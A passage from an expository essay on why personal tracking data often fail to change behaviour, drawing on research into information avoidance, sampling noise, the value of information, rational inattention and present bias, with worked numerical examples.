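Most of these effects are modest. After a 9.5% drop in logins, more than 90% still happen, and many people who avoid a figure today will see it next week. Avoidance therefore probably explains only a small part of why data fail to change behaviour. But it may matter most for the people who most need the data. Olafsson and Pagel found in *The Ostrich in Us* that people paid less attention to their bank accounts once the balance turned negative, and less still as the overdraft grew.

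### Looking without changing one's mind

People can remain overconfident despite regular feedback that they cannot avoid seeing. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who repeatedly competed against one another for large rewards and learned after each round how they had done compared with the others. The managers kept predicting better results than their records justified. According to Raymond's summary of an earlier version, the economists judged this by comparing each manager's prediction with that of a Bayesian model, which makes efficient use of all the manager's past results.

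The managers also remembered their past results as better than they had been, and those with overly positive memories were more likely to make overconfident predictions. Huffman and colleagues consider this consistent with theories in which people distort their memories because they want to think well of themselves. The link alone does not prove that bad memory causes overconfidence, since confident people may also fill gaps in memory with successes. The economist John Conlon notes that researchers have found similar links between biased memories and biased expectations about self-control and stock market returns. An app that stores old readings should protect people from this kind of error, but only if they look back at the readings.

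People can also remember their past accurately and still not use it. The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect a task to take less time than it does, despite knowing that similar tasks have overrun. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Only about 30% finished by their predicted date. Even their estimates of how long they would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could averaged only 49 days.

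When making predictions, people in these studies thought mainly about how they would do the task, and seldom about how long earlier tasks had taken. They tended to blame past delays on one-off events, such as a broken computer. Their predictions became more realistic when the researchers asked them to connect past experience to the task ahead. The office worker could make the same mistake. After walking 5,000 steps a day for twenty weeks, she might blame rain in one week and a deadline in another, and expect to walk 8,000 a day next week.

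Researchers disagree about whether people give more weight to good news about themselves than to bad. Golman and colleagues cite an experiment by Mobius and colleagues (2014) in which people changed their opinion of their own ability more after good news than after bad. Even after good news, they changed it less than Bayesian updating would require. But Alexander Coutts, in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (2019), found that people gave more weight to bad news, whether or not they had a stake in the outcome. In *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* (2016), Shah and colleagues showed that a common test for a bias towards good news can find one even in simulated people who reason perfectly.

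We therefore cannot assume that people always resist bad news, and those who do may not be biased. Golman and colleagues explain that two rational people with different starting beliefs can react differently to the same evidence, because each has reason to doubt a source that contradicts those beliefs. If the office worker has good reason to think she walks 8,000 steps a day, a reading of 5,000 is partly evidence that the wristband is faulty.

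### What a device misses

Nolasco, Vargo and Kise (2025), in *AI Solutionism and Digital Self-Tracking with Wearables*, report that people who wore an Oura ring, which measures sleep, for a year said it had improved their sleep and habits, although its records showed no improvement. Nolasco and colleagues suspect that the wearers misread their data and wanted to believe the ring worked, but accept that people may have changed their habits in ways the ring could not detect. There was no comparison group, so the wearers' sleep might also have got worse without the ring. In interviews, long-term wearers complained that they learned nothing new from the ring or that its data contradicted how they felt.

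Devices record what sensors can pick up easily, such as heart rate. Nolasco and colleagues list pain, emotions and time with other people among the things devices leave out. Osler adds that a record focused on one person leaves out how money and social conditions affect that person's health. People may still trust the record over their own experience. Osler observes that someone who mentions sleeping badly may well be asked how many hours of sleep their Fitbit recorded.

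Sensors can also miscount. If the wristband misses one step in ten every day, the office worker can still compare January with June because both totals are too low by the same proportion. She cannot compare them if the error changes between those months. A wrist sensor relies on arm movements, so it may miss steps while she pushes a pram, and she could seem less active in her first months with a baby than she was.

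Missing days can make an average misleading, because people rarely leave a device off at random. Suppose someone walks 6,000 steps on five days of the week and 2,500 on the other two, an average of 5,000 a day. If she leaves her wristband off on the two quiet days, her average over the recorded days is 6,000. If the app counts the missing days as zero, it is about 4,300. She could appear to gain or lose hundreds of steps a day just by changing when she wears the wristband.

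### How much of a change is chance

For *You can't really control life*, Bergroth interviewed 14 Finnish self-trackers. He argues that a single reading, such as one day's steps, means little until people can compare it with other readings. One man who had weighed himself about 5,000 times said this made his weight feel real to him. But Bergroth found that the connections people hoped to discover between what they did and how they felt could be very hard to identify. Ordinary variation is one likely reason.

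Suppose that the office worker's steps vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 3,000, and that each day is independent of the last. She starts taking the stairs and afterwards averages 500 more steps a day. By the usual 5% standard, she can rule out chance only if the rise is at least 1.96 times its standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. With *n* days before the change and *n* days after it, the standard error is 3,000 × √(2/*n*), so she needs

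*n* = 2 × (1.96 × 3,000 ÷ 500)² ≈ 277 days

on each side, or about a year and a half in all. Most people will not wait that long before deciding whether the stairs are working. If they compare one 30-day month with the next, someone whose habits haven't changed at all will still see a rise of 500 steps or more about 26% of the time. An app that congratulates her on such a rise will often be congratulating her on nothing.

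Even with 277 days, she has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true rise of 500, because the observed rise would fall below 500 about half the time. For an 80% chance, she would need more than 560 days on each side. Days are also not independent, since an illness or a heatwave affects several in a row. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.3 and fades steadily after that, she would need about 510 days instead of 277. Comparing whole weeks helps a little by removing the difference between weekdays and weekends. But over such long periods, the seasons change and people move house or change jobs, so the stairs would no longer be the only possible cause.

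Large changes are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise of 1,000 steps a day takes about 70 days of data on each side of the change, while detecting the rise of 1,800 that some reviews attribute to trackers takes only 22. Daily data can therefore show someone a large change fairly quickly, but they are poor at showing whether one small adjustment helped.

The more possible links a person checks, the more likely one is to appear by chance. Someone who checks whether coffee, alcohol, exercise, screen time and late meals affect sleep, mood, heart rate and weight has 20 pairs to compare. If none of the pairs is connected and the comparisons are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. A pattern found this way needs to be tested on new data, ideally by deliberately changing the supposed cause, as the man with panic attacks did when he gave up coffee.

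### When it makes sense to discount a tracker

A person who doubts her tracker may be making excuses or may be right, and the size of the likely error helps to tell which. Suppose the office worker believed that she walked 8,000 steps a day and thought she could easily be out by 1,000. Her wristband shows an average of 5,000. If the wristband's average could just as easily be out by 1,000, she should give both equal weight and settle on 6,500. In general, the weight she should give to the wristband is

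*s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of her own uncertainty and *e* that of the wristband's error. If *e* is 500, the wristband gets 80% of the weight and her estimate falls to 5,600. If *e* is 2,000, it gets only 20% and she should still believe that she walks about 7,400. Ignoring the reading altogether would be right only if it told her almost nothing.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the news is welcome. If she would have accepted a reading of 11,000 from the same wristband without question, the inaccuracy of wristbands doesn't justify rejecting a reading of 5,000. A specific objection, such as "it doesn't count the steps I take at the office", is better than a general one because she can test it and it limits how large the error could be.

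She cannot blame chance for her average step count. The variation that hides a rise of 500 steps largely averages out over a long record. After 150 independent days, her average is accurate to within about 480 steps, apart from any fault in the device. Her best remaining objection is that she takes the wristband off at her desk. She could test this by keeping it on for a few weeks and counting the extra steps on office days. An extra 300 would mean that she walks about 5,300 steps a day and the original record was roughly right, while an extra 3,000 would justify her doubt.

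## When the data give no reason to act differently

Suppose the office worker keeps her wristband on at her desk for a few weeks, her recorded step count barely rises, and she accepts that she walks about 5,000 steps a day. Whether this gives her a reason to walk more depends on what she believed before, how a walk would benefit her, and what she would have to give up to take it. Decision theorists combine these into a single quantity called the value of information.

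### What a reading is worth

In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard asked how much a construction company should pay a spy to find out the lowest rival bid before submitting its own. His answer was the profit the company can expect if it bids after hearing from the spy, minus the profit it can expect if it bids now. Personal data have a value in the same sense. It is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing the data, minus the expected payoff of choosing now. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, write this as

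value of information = E[*v*(*q*)] − *v*(*p*).

Here *p* is what the person believes now, and *q* is what they will believe after seeing the data. For a given set of beliefs, *v* is the expected payoff of the best choice open to someone who holds them. E is the average over all the readings the person might get, weighted by probability.

Go back to the time before the office worker had a wristband, when she was wondering whether to take a walk every evening. The walk costs her 4 in time and effort. It brings her 10 if she is under-active and 2 if she already moves enough, and she puts the chance that she is under-active at 20%. Walking is then worth

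0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 − 4 = −0.4,

so she does better to stay at home, which is worth 0. With a perfectly accurate wristband, she can wait for the answer before she decides. If she turns out to be under-active, she walks and gains 10 − 4 = 6. If not, she stays at home and gains nothing. Choosing after seeing the data is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and since choosing now is worth 0, the data are worth 1.2. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes another common measure, the most a person should pay for the information. If the payoffs are in money and she is indifferent to risk, that is also 1.2.

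Now suppose she has to look after her father in the evenings, and arranging cover raises the cost of the walk to 11. Walking would leave her worse off by 1 if she is under-active and by 9 if she is not. She will stay at home whatever the wristband shows, so the same data are worth nothing. The data would also be worth nothing if the walk cost 4 but she already knew that she was under-active, because she would walk and gain 6 with or without them. De Lara and Gossner prove that, in general, information is worth nothing exactly when some choice that is best now would still be best after every possible reading.

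People can therefore learn something from their data and still have no reason to act on it. At a cost of 4, the walk is worth taking only if the chance that she is under-active is above 25%. If a reading raises her estimate from 20% to 23%, her best choice is still to skip the walk. The table gives the value of less accurate wristbands, which sometimes report low activity by mistake.

| Chance of a "low activity" report if she is under-active | Chance of the same report if she is not | Her belief that she is under-active after the report | Value of the data |
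|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 60% | 40% | 27% | 0.08 |
| 55% | 45% | 23% | 0 |

Each wristband in the table is a noisier version of the one above it. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that a noisier version of some data can never be more useful than the original, whatever decision a person faces. He also proved the converse. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, if every rational decision-maker would find one source at least as useful as another, the second must be equivalent to a noisier version of the first. Having no data is equivalent to having the noisiest possible version, so free data can never leave a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

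Data are worth most to people who are undecided. A perfectly accurate wristband is worth 1.5 to someone who thinks they have a 25% chance of being under-active, the level at which walking and staying at home are equally good. It is worth 0.3 to someone who puts the chance at 5%, and 0.2 to someone who puts it at 90%.

### Reasonable grounds for carrying on as before

Many users of trackers say they already knew what their data showed. "It really did just confirm what I already knew," said one participant quoted by Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues. In another study they reviewed, none of the participants felt that they had learned anything new from feedback on their mobile browsing or that it had made them want to change. A third study used coloured lights to show people how stressed they were, and one participant complained that they already knew they were stressed and having a bad day.

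Already knowing what the data show explains why they made no difference, but it doesn't explain the behaviour itself. In the example, someone who already knows that she is under-active has good reason to ignore the wristband, but she should already be walking. If she isn't, either the walk is not worth it to her or she is failing to do what she thinks best.

Sometimes people learn something new but have no better option. Participants in a sleep study were surprised by how much they moved at night, but did not see it as a problem to solve. One participant pointed out that the system could not show whether the noise disturbing their sleep was their own snoring, which left them with nothing to try. By contrast, a woman in the same study saw that her bedroom was too hot on some nights and used a fan. In another study, a man found that he was spending more time and money on the bus than he had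 expected, and bought a bicycle. Both learned something new and had an alternative they could afford. The office worker with a father to look after has no such alternative. A later section examines this kind of constraint.

People may also judge that the disadvantages of a change outweigh the benefits, even if it would improve their health. The transtheoretical model, a psychological theory that divides behaviour change into stages, calls one of them contemplation: people know about a problem but see more disadvantages than advantages in changing. If the burden of the walk were 9 for the office worker instead of 4, even perfect data would be worth only 0.2 to her, because she would gain just 1 from walking if she were under-active, and there is only a one-in-five chance that she is. Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues found that many insights prompted the reaction "Huh, I didn't know that" and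 no wish to do anything about it.

### Acceptance epiphanies

Collins, Cox and colleagues (2014), in *Barriers to engagement with a personal informatics productivity tool*, encouraged students to use RescueTime, a program that tracks how people spend their time on a computer. They hoped the students would get better at estimating how long they spent on social networking sites, but the students barely used the program. The researchers concluded from later interviews that RescueTime's figures did not stand out, lacked context, were not credible and came without advice on what to do.

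The same research produced the idea of an "acceptance epiphany", in which people respond to an insight by accepting things as they are. One participant said of a regular slump in productivity, "It made me accept that the unproductive period just is what it is." Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues found one other example, from a study that showed people what their web browsing revealed about them. A participant in that study said, "Google already knows everything about me." That sounds more like resignation than insight, since the participant may have thought it was too late to do anything.

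Acceptance can be a sensible response. Someone who had blamed the slump on laziness might see from the records that it comes every afternoon, however hard they try, and stop wasting effort on it. Data can even be valuable because they reduce the behaviour a designer wanted to encourage. Suppose the office worker thinks there is a 60% chance that she is under-active, so she walks every evening. Perfect data are worth 0.8 to her, entirely because she may learn that she can stop. If she did stop, a trial that counted only steps would treat the drop as a failure, even though she had benefited.

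But acceptance can also be an excuse. A record of unproductive afternoons shows that the slump is regular, not that it is unavoidable. Someone who has never tried a shorter lunch or an earlier night cannot tell from the record whether either would help. Two interview remarks are too few to show how common acceptance epiphanies are, or how often people accept a problem for good reasons.

### Looking has a cost too

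So far the example has assumed that the office worker can check her data without effort. In practice she has to open the app, find the right chart and work out what it means. If that effort outweighs a benefit of 1.2, she is better off not looking, even if the reading is perfect.

The economist Christopher Sims developed this idea into the theory of rational inattention, in which people leave freely available information unused because they can process only a limited amount. Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, separates the cost of "wiring", such as a newspaper subscription or an internet connection, from the effort of turning information into decisions. He expects processing to be the larger burden for most individuals. A wristband removes most of the effort of counting steps, but its wearer still has to decide what to do about the count that evening.

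Sims measures information in bits. One bit is the amount of uncertainty that disappears when someone learns the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, describe a standard version of the theory, in which people choose both what to do and how carefully to look, so as to make

expected payoff − λ × information processed

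as large as possible. Here λ is the cost of processing each bit.

The office worker would need 0.72 bits of information to find out for certain whether she is under-active. If processing each bit takes effort equal to 2 units of benefit, certainty would take 1.44 units of effort, more than the 1.2 she would gain. A quick glance that gives her the right answer 80% of the time takes only 0.18 bits, or 0.36 units of effort, and is worth 0.64 (second row of the table). She therefore gains from glancing at the screen but not from studying the chart. If each bit took more than about 9.9 units of effort, even the briefest glance would not be worthwhile. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that people who find information hard to process, or who hold strong prior beliefs, may consider only a single course of action.

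The theory fits the nurses in Rooksby's interviews, who stopped comparing step counts that were the same every day. Once they could predict the number, checking it again would have taught them almost nothing. The theory may also explain why students ignored RescueTime. In a companion study, Collins found "incredibly low engagement" with the same program and concluded that users needed external motivation. But the students might equally have been avoiding bad news, or have seen nothing wrong with how they spent their time.

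Rational inattention can be made to fit any case after the fact, because a high enough λ would justify ignoring anything. It can be tested more fairly by checking whether people pay more attention when more is at stake, as Maćkowiak and colleagues say they should. The bank customers Olafsson and Pagel studied seem to have done the opposite, looking at their accounts less as their overdrafts grew. A wish to avoid unpleasant figures explains this better than rational inattention alone.

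### People who want to change and do not

Many people who track their exercise or spending say they want to change but don't. Data that give no reason to change cannot explain all of these cases.

The value of information cannot account for these people, because it is calculated as if everyone takes the best option once they have seen the data. If the office worker learns that she is under-active, the calculation includes the 6 she would gain by walking, even if she decides the walk is worth taking and then stays on the sofa, gaining nothing. She had a reason to act but didn't, which is a failure of follow-through and belongs to a later link in the chain.

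Blackwell's guarantee that free data do no harm also depends on people choosing the best action after every reading. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that more informative data can make things worse for people who follow some other rule. Suppose the office worker believes there is a 60% chance that she is under-active, and walks every evening, which is worth 2.8 to her. She then buys the wristband in the third row of the table, which is right 60% of the time, and skips the walk whenever it reports that she is active enough, which happens 48% of the time. Even after such a report, there is still a 50% chance that she is under-active, so the walk would be worth 2. Skipping these walks reduces her expected payoff from 2.8 to 1.84.

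As an economist might argue, behaviour is sometimes a better guide to what people want than their words. If the office worker stays on the sofa, the walk may be more of a burden to her than she admits. When she says "I want to walk more", she may only mean that she would like to be fitter if it took no time. But explaining every case this way assumes, without showing it, that people never act against their own judgement.

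One way to tell the cases apart is to ask people, before they see their data, which reading would lead them to change and what they would then do. If the office worker can't think of one, her unchanged behaviour in June is no sign of irrationality. But if she says she will walk after dinner if her average is below 6,000, and then stays at home when it turns out to be 5,000, without any new objection to walking, something other than a lack of reasons is stopping her. Trials seldom settle whether people were irrational, because they usually measure only whether people changed, and not what they believed, wanted and were able to do.

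### A smoker who does not want to stop

Suppose a smoker knows the risks, enjoys smoking and has no wish to give it up. If he values the pleasure at 10 a week and thinks the harm is between 7 and 9, an app that counts his cigarettes and calculates the harm exactly is worth nothing to him, because he would go on smoking whatever it showed. If he instead thought the harm was probably 9 but had a 10% chance of being 14, the app would be worth 0.4, because he would stop if it showed 14, which gives him a 10% chance of avoiding a net loss of 4.

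The trials that told smokers about their genetic risk found no clear effect on their behaviour. Smoking is dangerous with or without a risky gene variant, so someone who had weighed the dangers might well make the same choice after either result. We therefore can't tell from the trials' findings whether the smokers were acting rationally.

The smoker's position is weaker than it looks, however. He may know that smoking kills people without really believing that it could kill him, in which case he has not fully taken in the information. He may also overestimate what he would lose by stopping, since some of his pleasure is probably relief from a craving that smoking causes. If he would miss cigarettes badly for three months and hardly at all after that, then 10 a week greatly overstates his long-term loss. Hearing from people who stopped a year ago might then give him a reason to quit, even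 though another count of his cigarettes would not. He may also be giving too little weight to harm decades away, which the next section discusses.

Suppose he has made none of these mistakes. The calculation includes only what he cares about, so he may still have moral reasons to stop, or at least to smoke outside, if his family breathes the smoke. Philosophers disagree about whether people's reasons depend on their desires. If reasons do depend on desires, and stopping would serve none of his desires better than smoking does, he has no reason to stop for his own sake. If they don't, the damage to his health may be a reason to stop whether he cares about it or not, but it was already a reason before he opened the app.

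## Heuristics and present bias in decisions about one's own behaviour

Suppose the office worker's data do give her a good reason to walk more. She still has to decide whether to walk this evening, and she will probably rely on a heuristic, or rule of thumb, since hardly anyone calculates expected payoffs for such a decision. She will also be weighing effort now against later benefits. Either the heuristic or the delay in benefits can lead her to a decision that does not match her reasons.

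### Two views of simple rules

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes three heuristics for judging probabilities and quantities. With representativeness, people judge whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. With availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With anchoring, they start from an available number and adjust it. Tversky and Kahneman compared these heuristics to judging distance by how sharp an object looks. Sharpness is a useful clue, but people who rely on it overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on clear days. They concluded that heuristics take little effort and usually work, but also produce predictable errors.

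On this view, the office worker could make three predictable errors. She may think her month was more active than it was, because two long Sunday walks come to mind more easily than ten evenings on the sofa. She may count a day with a gym class as active because it resembles an active day, even if she sat for the rest of it. When she guesses how many steps she needs for her health, she may start from the app's 10,000 and adjust too little. A daily count should correct the first two errors if she looks at it, but the third comes from the dashboard itself.

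The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer takes a more favourable view of heuristics. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, complain that the word "heuristic" changed in the 1970s from meaning a method for making computers smart to meaning an explanation of why people are not smart. They write that researchers kept saying heuristics are sometimes good, but designed almost every experiment to show people breaking a rule of logic or probability. Gigerenzer (2016), in the *Behavioral Economics Guide 2016*, gives examples of simple rules that work well. People who predicted Wimbledon winners only by whether they recognised a player's name did at least as well as the official rankings and the experts' seedings. Doctors use short decision trees to decide whether someone with a sprained ankle needs an X-ray.

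A rule that ignores information can be more accurate because it also ignores noise. Suppose the office worker wants to know how much she usually walks on a Tuesday. Her true averages for different weekdays typically lie 500 steps from her overall average, and her steps on any one day have a standard deviation of 3,000. After four weeks she has only four Tuesdays, and their average has a typical error of 3,000 ÷ √4 = 1,500 steps. Her overall average uses all 28 days, so chance adds an error of only about 570. Including the 500 steps she gets wrong by ignoring the weekday, the typical error is

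√(570² + 500²) ≈ 760 steps.

The cruder figure is about twice as accurate, and the Tuesday average overtakes it only after about 31 weeks. So on Gigerenzer's view, someone who follows a rule such as "if I'm under 6,000 at dinner, I go out" may do as well as someone who studies every chart, and extra charts could make decisions worse.

Both sides accept that heuristics often work, but whether a particular rule works for the office worker depends on her situation. "I was busy today, so I must have moved enough" is a reasonable rule for a ward nurse, who spends a busy day on her feet. It is almost always wrong for someone who spends a busy day at a desk. She could learn this from her step count, but only if she compares it with how busy she was.

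### Present bias

Economists usually model present bias, the extra weight people give to the present, with two numbers. Delta (δ) reduces the value of a payoff by the same proportion for each further day of waiting. Beta (β) reduces the value of everything that is not happening now, by the same proportion however far away it is. If *u*₀ is today's payoff, *u*₁ tomorrow's and so on, the value of a course of action to someone deciding today is

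*u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …).

Someone with a β of 1 has no present bias. The lower β is, the more the present counts.

In a 2010 lecture, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, the economist David Laibson illustrates present bias with a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour. A present-biased person may choose the shorter massage now but prefer the longer one if both options are delayed by a week, although the extra wait is still an hour.

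The same reversal can defeat the office worker's evening walk. In this new example, the walk costs her 5 in effort at the time and brings benefits worth 8 later. Her β is 0.6 and her δ is 1, so delay beyond the present makes no further difference. When she plans a walk for tomorrow, both the effort and the benefits lie in the future, and the walk is worth

0.6 × (8 − 5) = 1.8.

She decides to go. When tomorrow evening comes, the effort is immediate and β no longer reduces it, so the walk is worth

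0.6 × 8 − 5 = −0.2.

She decides to stay at home, and the walk she now plans for the following evening is again worth 1.8. She can keep postponing the walk like this from January to June.

Suppose her wristband then shows that she is less active than she thought, and she raises her estimate of the benefits from 8 to 8.2. The plan becomes slightly more attractive, at 1.92. But when the time comes, the walk is worth 0.6 × 8.2 − 5 = −0.08, and she still stays at home. She will go only if she believes the benefits are worth more than

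5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 8.33.

Someone without present bias would walk for any benefit above 5. If the office worker puts the benefit between 5 and 8.33, she will keep planning walks and then changing her mind. A reading that raises her estimate within that range gives her a better reason to walk but doesn't make her walk more. Making the walk easier could work better. If the benefit stays at 8, she will go once the effort falls below 4.8. A small payment on the night could also be enough to get her to go.

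The smoker from the previous section, who values his pleasure at 10 a week, would have stopped if his app had shown that the harm was 14. But if nearly all of that harm is decades away and his β is 0.6, it counts for only 8.4 in today's decision, so he keeps smoking. The app would have to show harm of more than about 16.7 to make him stop.

Present bias can even make accurate data harmful. Someone with a β of 0.75 might think the benefits of the walk are equally likely to be 6 or 10. The average is 8, so this evening the walk is worth 0.75 × 8 − 5 = 1, and she goes. If she learns from a perfect reading that the benefit is only 6, the walk is worth −0.5 and she stays at home, even though the benefit is still greater than the effort of 5. The same data would help the office worker, whose β is 0.6. Without them she stays at home, but a reading of 10 would make the walk worth 1, and she would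 go.

### Knowing about one's own present bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, distinguish naive people, who do not foresee their own present bias, from sophisticated people, who do. The difference matters most for a task that someone has to do once, such as cancelling a subscription she no longer uses. Suppose cancelling takes effort worth 10, and each day's delay adds 1 to a later bill. If she weights future burdens by a β of 0.6, the burden of cancelling today is 10, while the burden of cancelling tomorrow seems to be only 0.6 × (10 + 1) = 6.6. A naive person therefore puts it off until tomorrow, when she faces the same comparison again, and she may never cancel.

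A sophisticated person knows that tomorrow will be no easier. She might accept a delay of six days, when the burden seems to be 9.6, but not seven, when it seems to be 10.2. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore conclude that when the burden of acting is immediate, a small present bias can severely harm only naive people.

Sophisticated people also have a reason to restrict their own future choices. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, analyses a consumer who can put savings into an asset that takes time to sell, which prevents the consumer from spending the money on impulse. The office worker might similarly arrange to meet a friend for the walk. She will do this only if she expects to skip the walk otherwise, and she could learn to expect that from her step record. Twenty weeks at 5,000 steps are good evidence that she will not walk tomorrow either. The most useful thing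 she can learn from the data may be that her plans fail, rather than that she is under-active.

### Paying for a gym and not going

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) looked for present bias in the records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Members could pay monthly, yearly or per visit. Those on monthly contracts that cost more than $70 went an average of 4.3 times a month, so they paid more than $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $100. About 80% would have saved money by paying per visit, and the average loss over a membership was about $600.

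Members may have expected to go more often than they did. When DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 gym users at a shopping centre how often they would go the next month, the average answer was 9.5 visits, while the average in the clubs' records was 4.17. The two averages come from different people, and the survey was small. But the researchers also asked the 48 to imagine going five times a month, and 30 then preferred the ten-visit pass, so they seem to have understood the prices but misjudged how often they would go.

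A sophisticated person with present bias might deliberately buy a monthly membership because visits that cost nothing extra are easier to make. That could explain the fees, but not why people were slow to cancel after they stopped going. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187, although cancelling took only a letter or a trip to the club. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a sophisticated member with a β of 0.8 who never expected to return would cancel within about five days, while a naive member with a β of 0.7 would take about as long as real members did.

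DellaVigna and Malmendier also considered whether members might not have known about the cheaper option. However, one health insurer told its customers that they could either pay $6 a visit or get a discount on a membership, and those who chose a monthly membership still paid an average of $10.31 a visit. Enjoying belonging to a gym without going often would not explain why monthly members were 17% more likely than annual members to be still enrolled after the first year, since people who had committed to a full year should have been at least as keen to stay. Sales pressure could explain much of the pattern, but not the overoptimistic forecasts. The researchers also could not rule out that people overestimate how efficient they will be, and wrongly expect to have more free time next month.

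Annual memberships ended unless people renewed them. In a small group with long enough records, members averaged 4.36 visits a month in the first year, and those who renewed averaged 5.98 in the second. Most people who rarely went had let their memberships lapse. They apparently used what they knew about their attendance when they could leave by doing nothing. Monthly members who rarely went had to cancel, and many put it off. The study did not test whether showing people how often they went would have helped.

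### How strong present bias is

The β of 0.6 in the walking example represents fairly strong present bias. DellaVigna and Malmendier cite studies of real-world behaviour that put β between 0.5 and 0.8. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and estimated an average β of 0.94 for money and 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86) for other rewards. Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for rewards such as things people consume. An earlier review of 220 estimates, *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021), also found present bias on average, though results differed widely between studies. It found modest signs that researchers were more likely to report results that showed present bias.

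With a β of 0.75, the office worker would take the walk, because 0.75 × 8 − 5 = 1. She would fail to follow her plans only if the benefit were between 5 and about 6.67. For many people, then, present bias probably prevents an action only when its benefit is not much greater than the effort it takes. It is a less convincing explanation of why someone ignores data that show a large benefit for little effort, unless their present bias is unusually strong.

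### Targets as pass marks

Present bias affects how people weigh the effort of a walk against its later benefits, but they also use rules of thumb to interpret their step count. A round target such as 10,000 steps makes it easy to treat anything less as a failure, although the health benefits of walking do not suddenly appear at that number.

The psychologist Chip Heath and colleagues proposed in 1999 that people treat a goal as a reference point, so results below it feel like losses and results above it feel like gains. Au and Feldman successfully replicated this work in 2024, according to FORRT's *Goals as Reference Points*, an entry in a database of replications. They found strong support for the prediction that people are more willing to make an effort when a goal is near than when it is far.

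In the walking example, suppose reaching 10,000 steps gives the office worker satisfaction worth 1 that same evening, and a walk adds 2,000 steps. If she has 8,500 steps at dinner, the walk takes her past the target and is worth −0.2 + 1 = 0.8, so she goes. On an ordinary day she has 5,000, so the walk takes her only to 7,000 and is still worth −0.2. If she has already reached 10,000, a walk adds none of this satisfaction. The target therefore changes her decision only when she has between 8,000 and 9,999 steps at dinner.

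A pass mark can be useful because it saves thought and gives a present-biased person the immediate reward they need for effort whose other benefits come later. But the target has to be within reach. A target of 6,000 steps would give the office worker a reason to go out on most evenings, whereas with a target of 10,000 she mainly sees that she has failed again.

### Progress as permission to relax

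People who see that they are doing well may ease off. In *Goals as Excuses or Guides*, Fishbach and Dhar (2005) asked 45 female students who wanted to lose weight to colour in an arrow showing how far they were from their ideal weight. The arrow ended at 5 pounds for some and at 25 pounds for the others. Women with the short scale coloured in 80% of it on average, and those with the long scale coloured in 46%, so the long scale made the remaining distance look smaller. When each woman was then offered an apple or a chocolate bar as a parting gift, 85% of the long-scale group chose chocolate, compared with 58% of the short-scale group.

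The long-scale group reported having more weight to lose, about 12 pounds compared with 4. The effect seems to have come from how the distance looked, so an app could produce the same effect just by changing the length of a progress bar.

In a second experiment, 40 students wrote down how long they had studied the previous day, on a form that showed someone else's crossed-out answer. Although the two groups had studied for about the same time, those who saw "30 minutes" felt they were making more progress than those who saw "5 hours", and were more interested in going out, watching television and having fun.

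Fishbach and Dhar think the effect depends on how people interpret their actions. If the office worker sees a 9,000-step day as progress, she may feel free to rest tomorrow. If she sees it as a sign of how much she cares about walking, she is more likely to walk again. The theory is plausible but hard to refute, because it can explain both more walking and less unless researchers establish in advance which interpretation people hold. The chocolate result is also imprecise. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points to more than 50.

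A much larger literature deals with moral licensing, the idea that people who have just done something good feel free to do something worse. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) estimated a standardised effect of 0.31, but the finding has not replicated well. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports three failures to reproduce a well-known experiment on charitable giving and cooperation, the last with 940 people.

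Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random sample of published experiments that could be run online, using two and a half times as many participants. Across the 25 findings they compared, moral licensing appeared in 73% of the originals but only 8% of the repeats. In 20% of the repeats, good behaviour led to more good behaviour, and the remaining 72% showed no clear effect. The original experiments had typically been too small to detect even the effects they reported.

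Online experiments may miss the effect of being watched, however. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments, found a standardised effect of 0.65 when other people were watching and 0.13 when nobody was. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced these figures to 0.51 and about zero. Perhaps people who have shown others that they are good can lapse without damaging their reputation. The office worker usually reads her step count alone, so on this evidence a good day should give her little moral licence.

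These results do not refute the chocolate experiment, since dieting is not obviously a moral matter, but they are a reason not to rely on it until someone repeats it with many more people. People can also relax too soon simply because they overestimate their progress. Research on "progress bias", described by the University of Colorado Boulder, found that people give more weight to their successes towards a goal than to their lapses, and so think they are further ahead than they are. The researchers recommend closer monitoring. A dieter who skips a 300-calorie snack and later eats a 300-calorie dessert may feel that she has made progress, but a running total would show none.

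### Safe readings and sunburn

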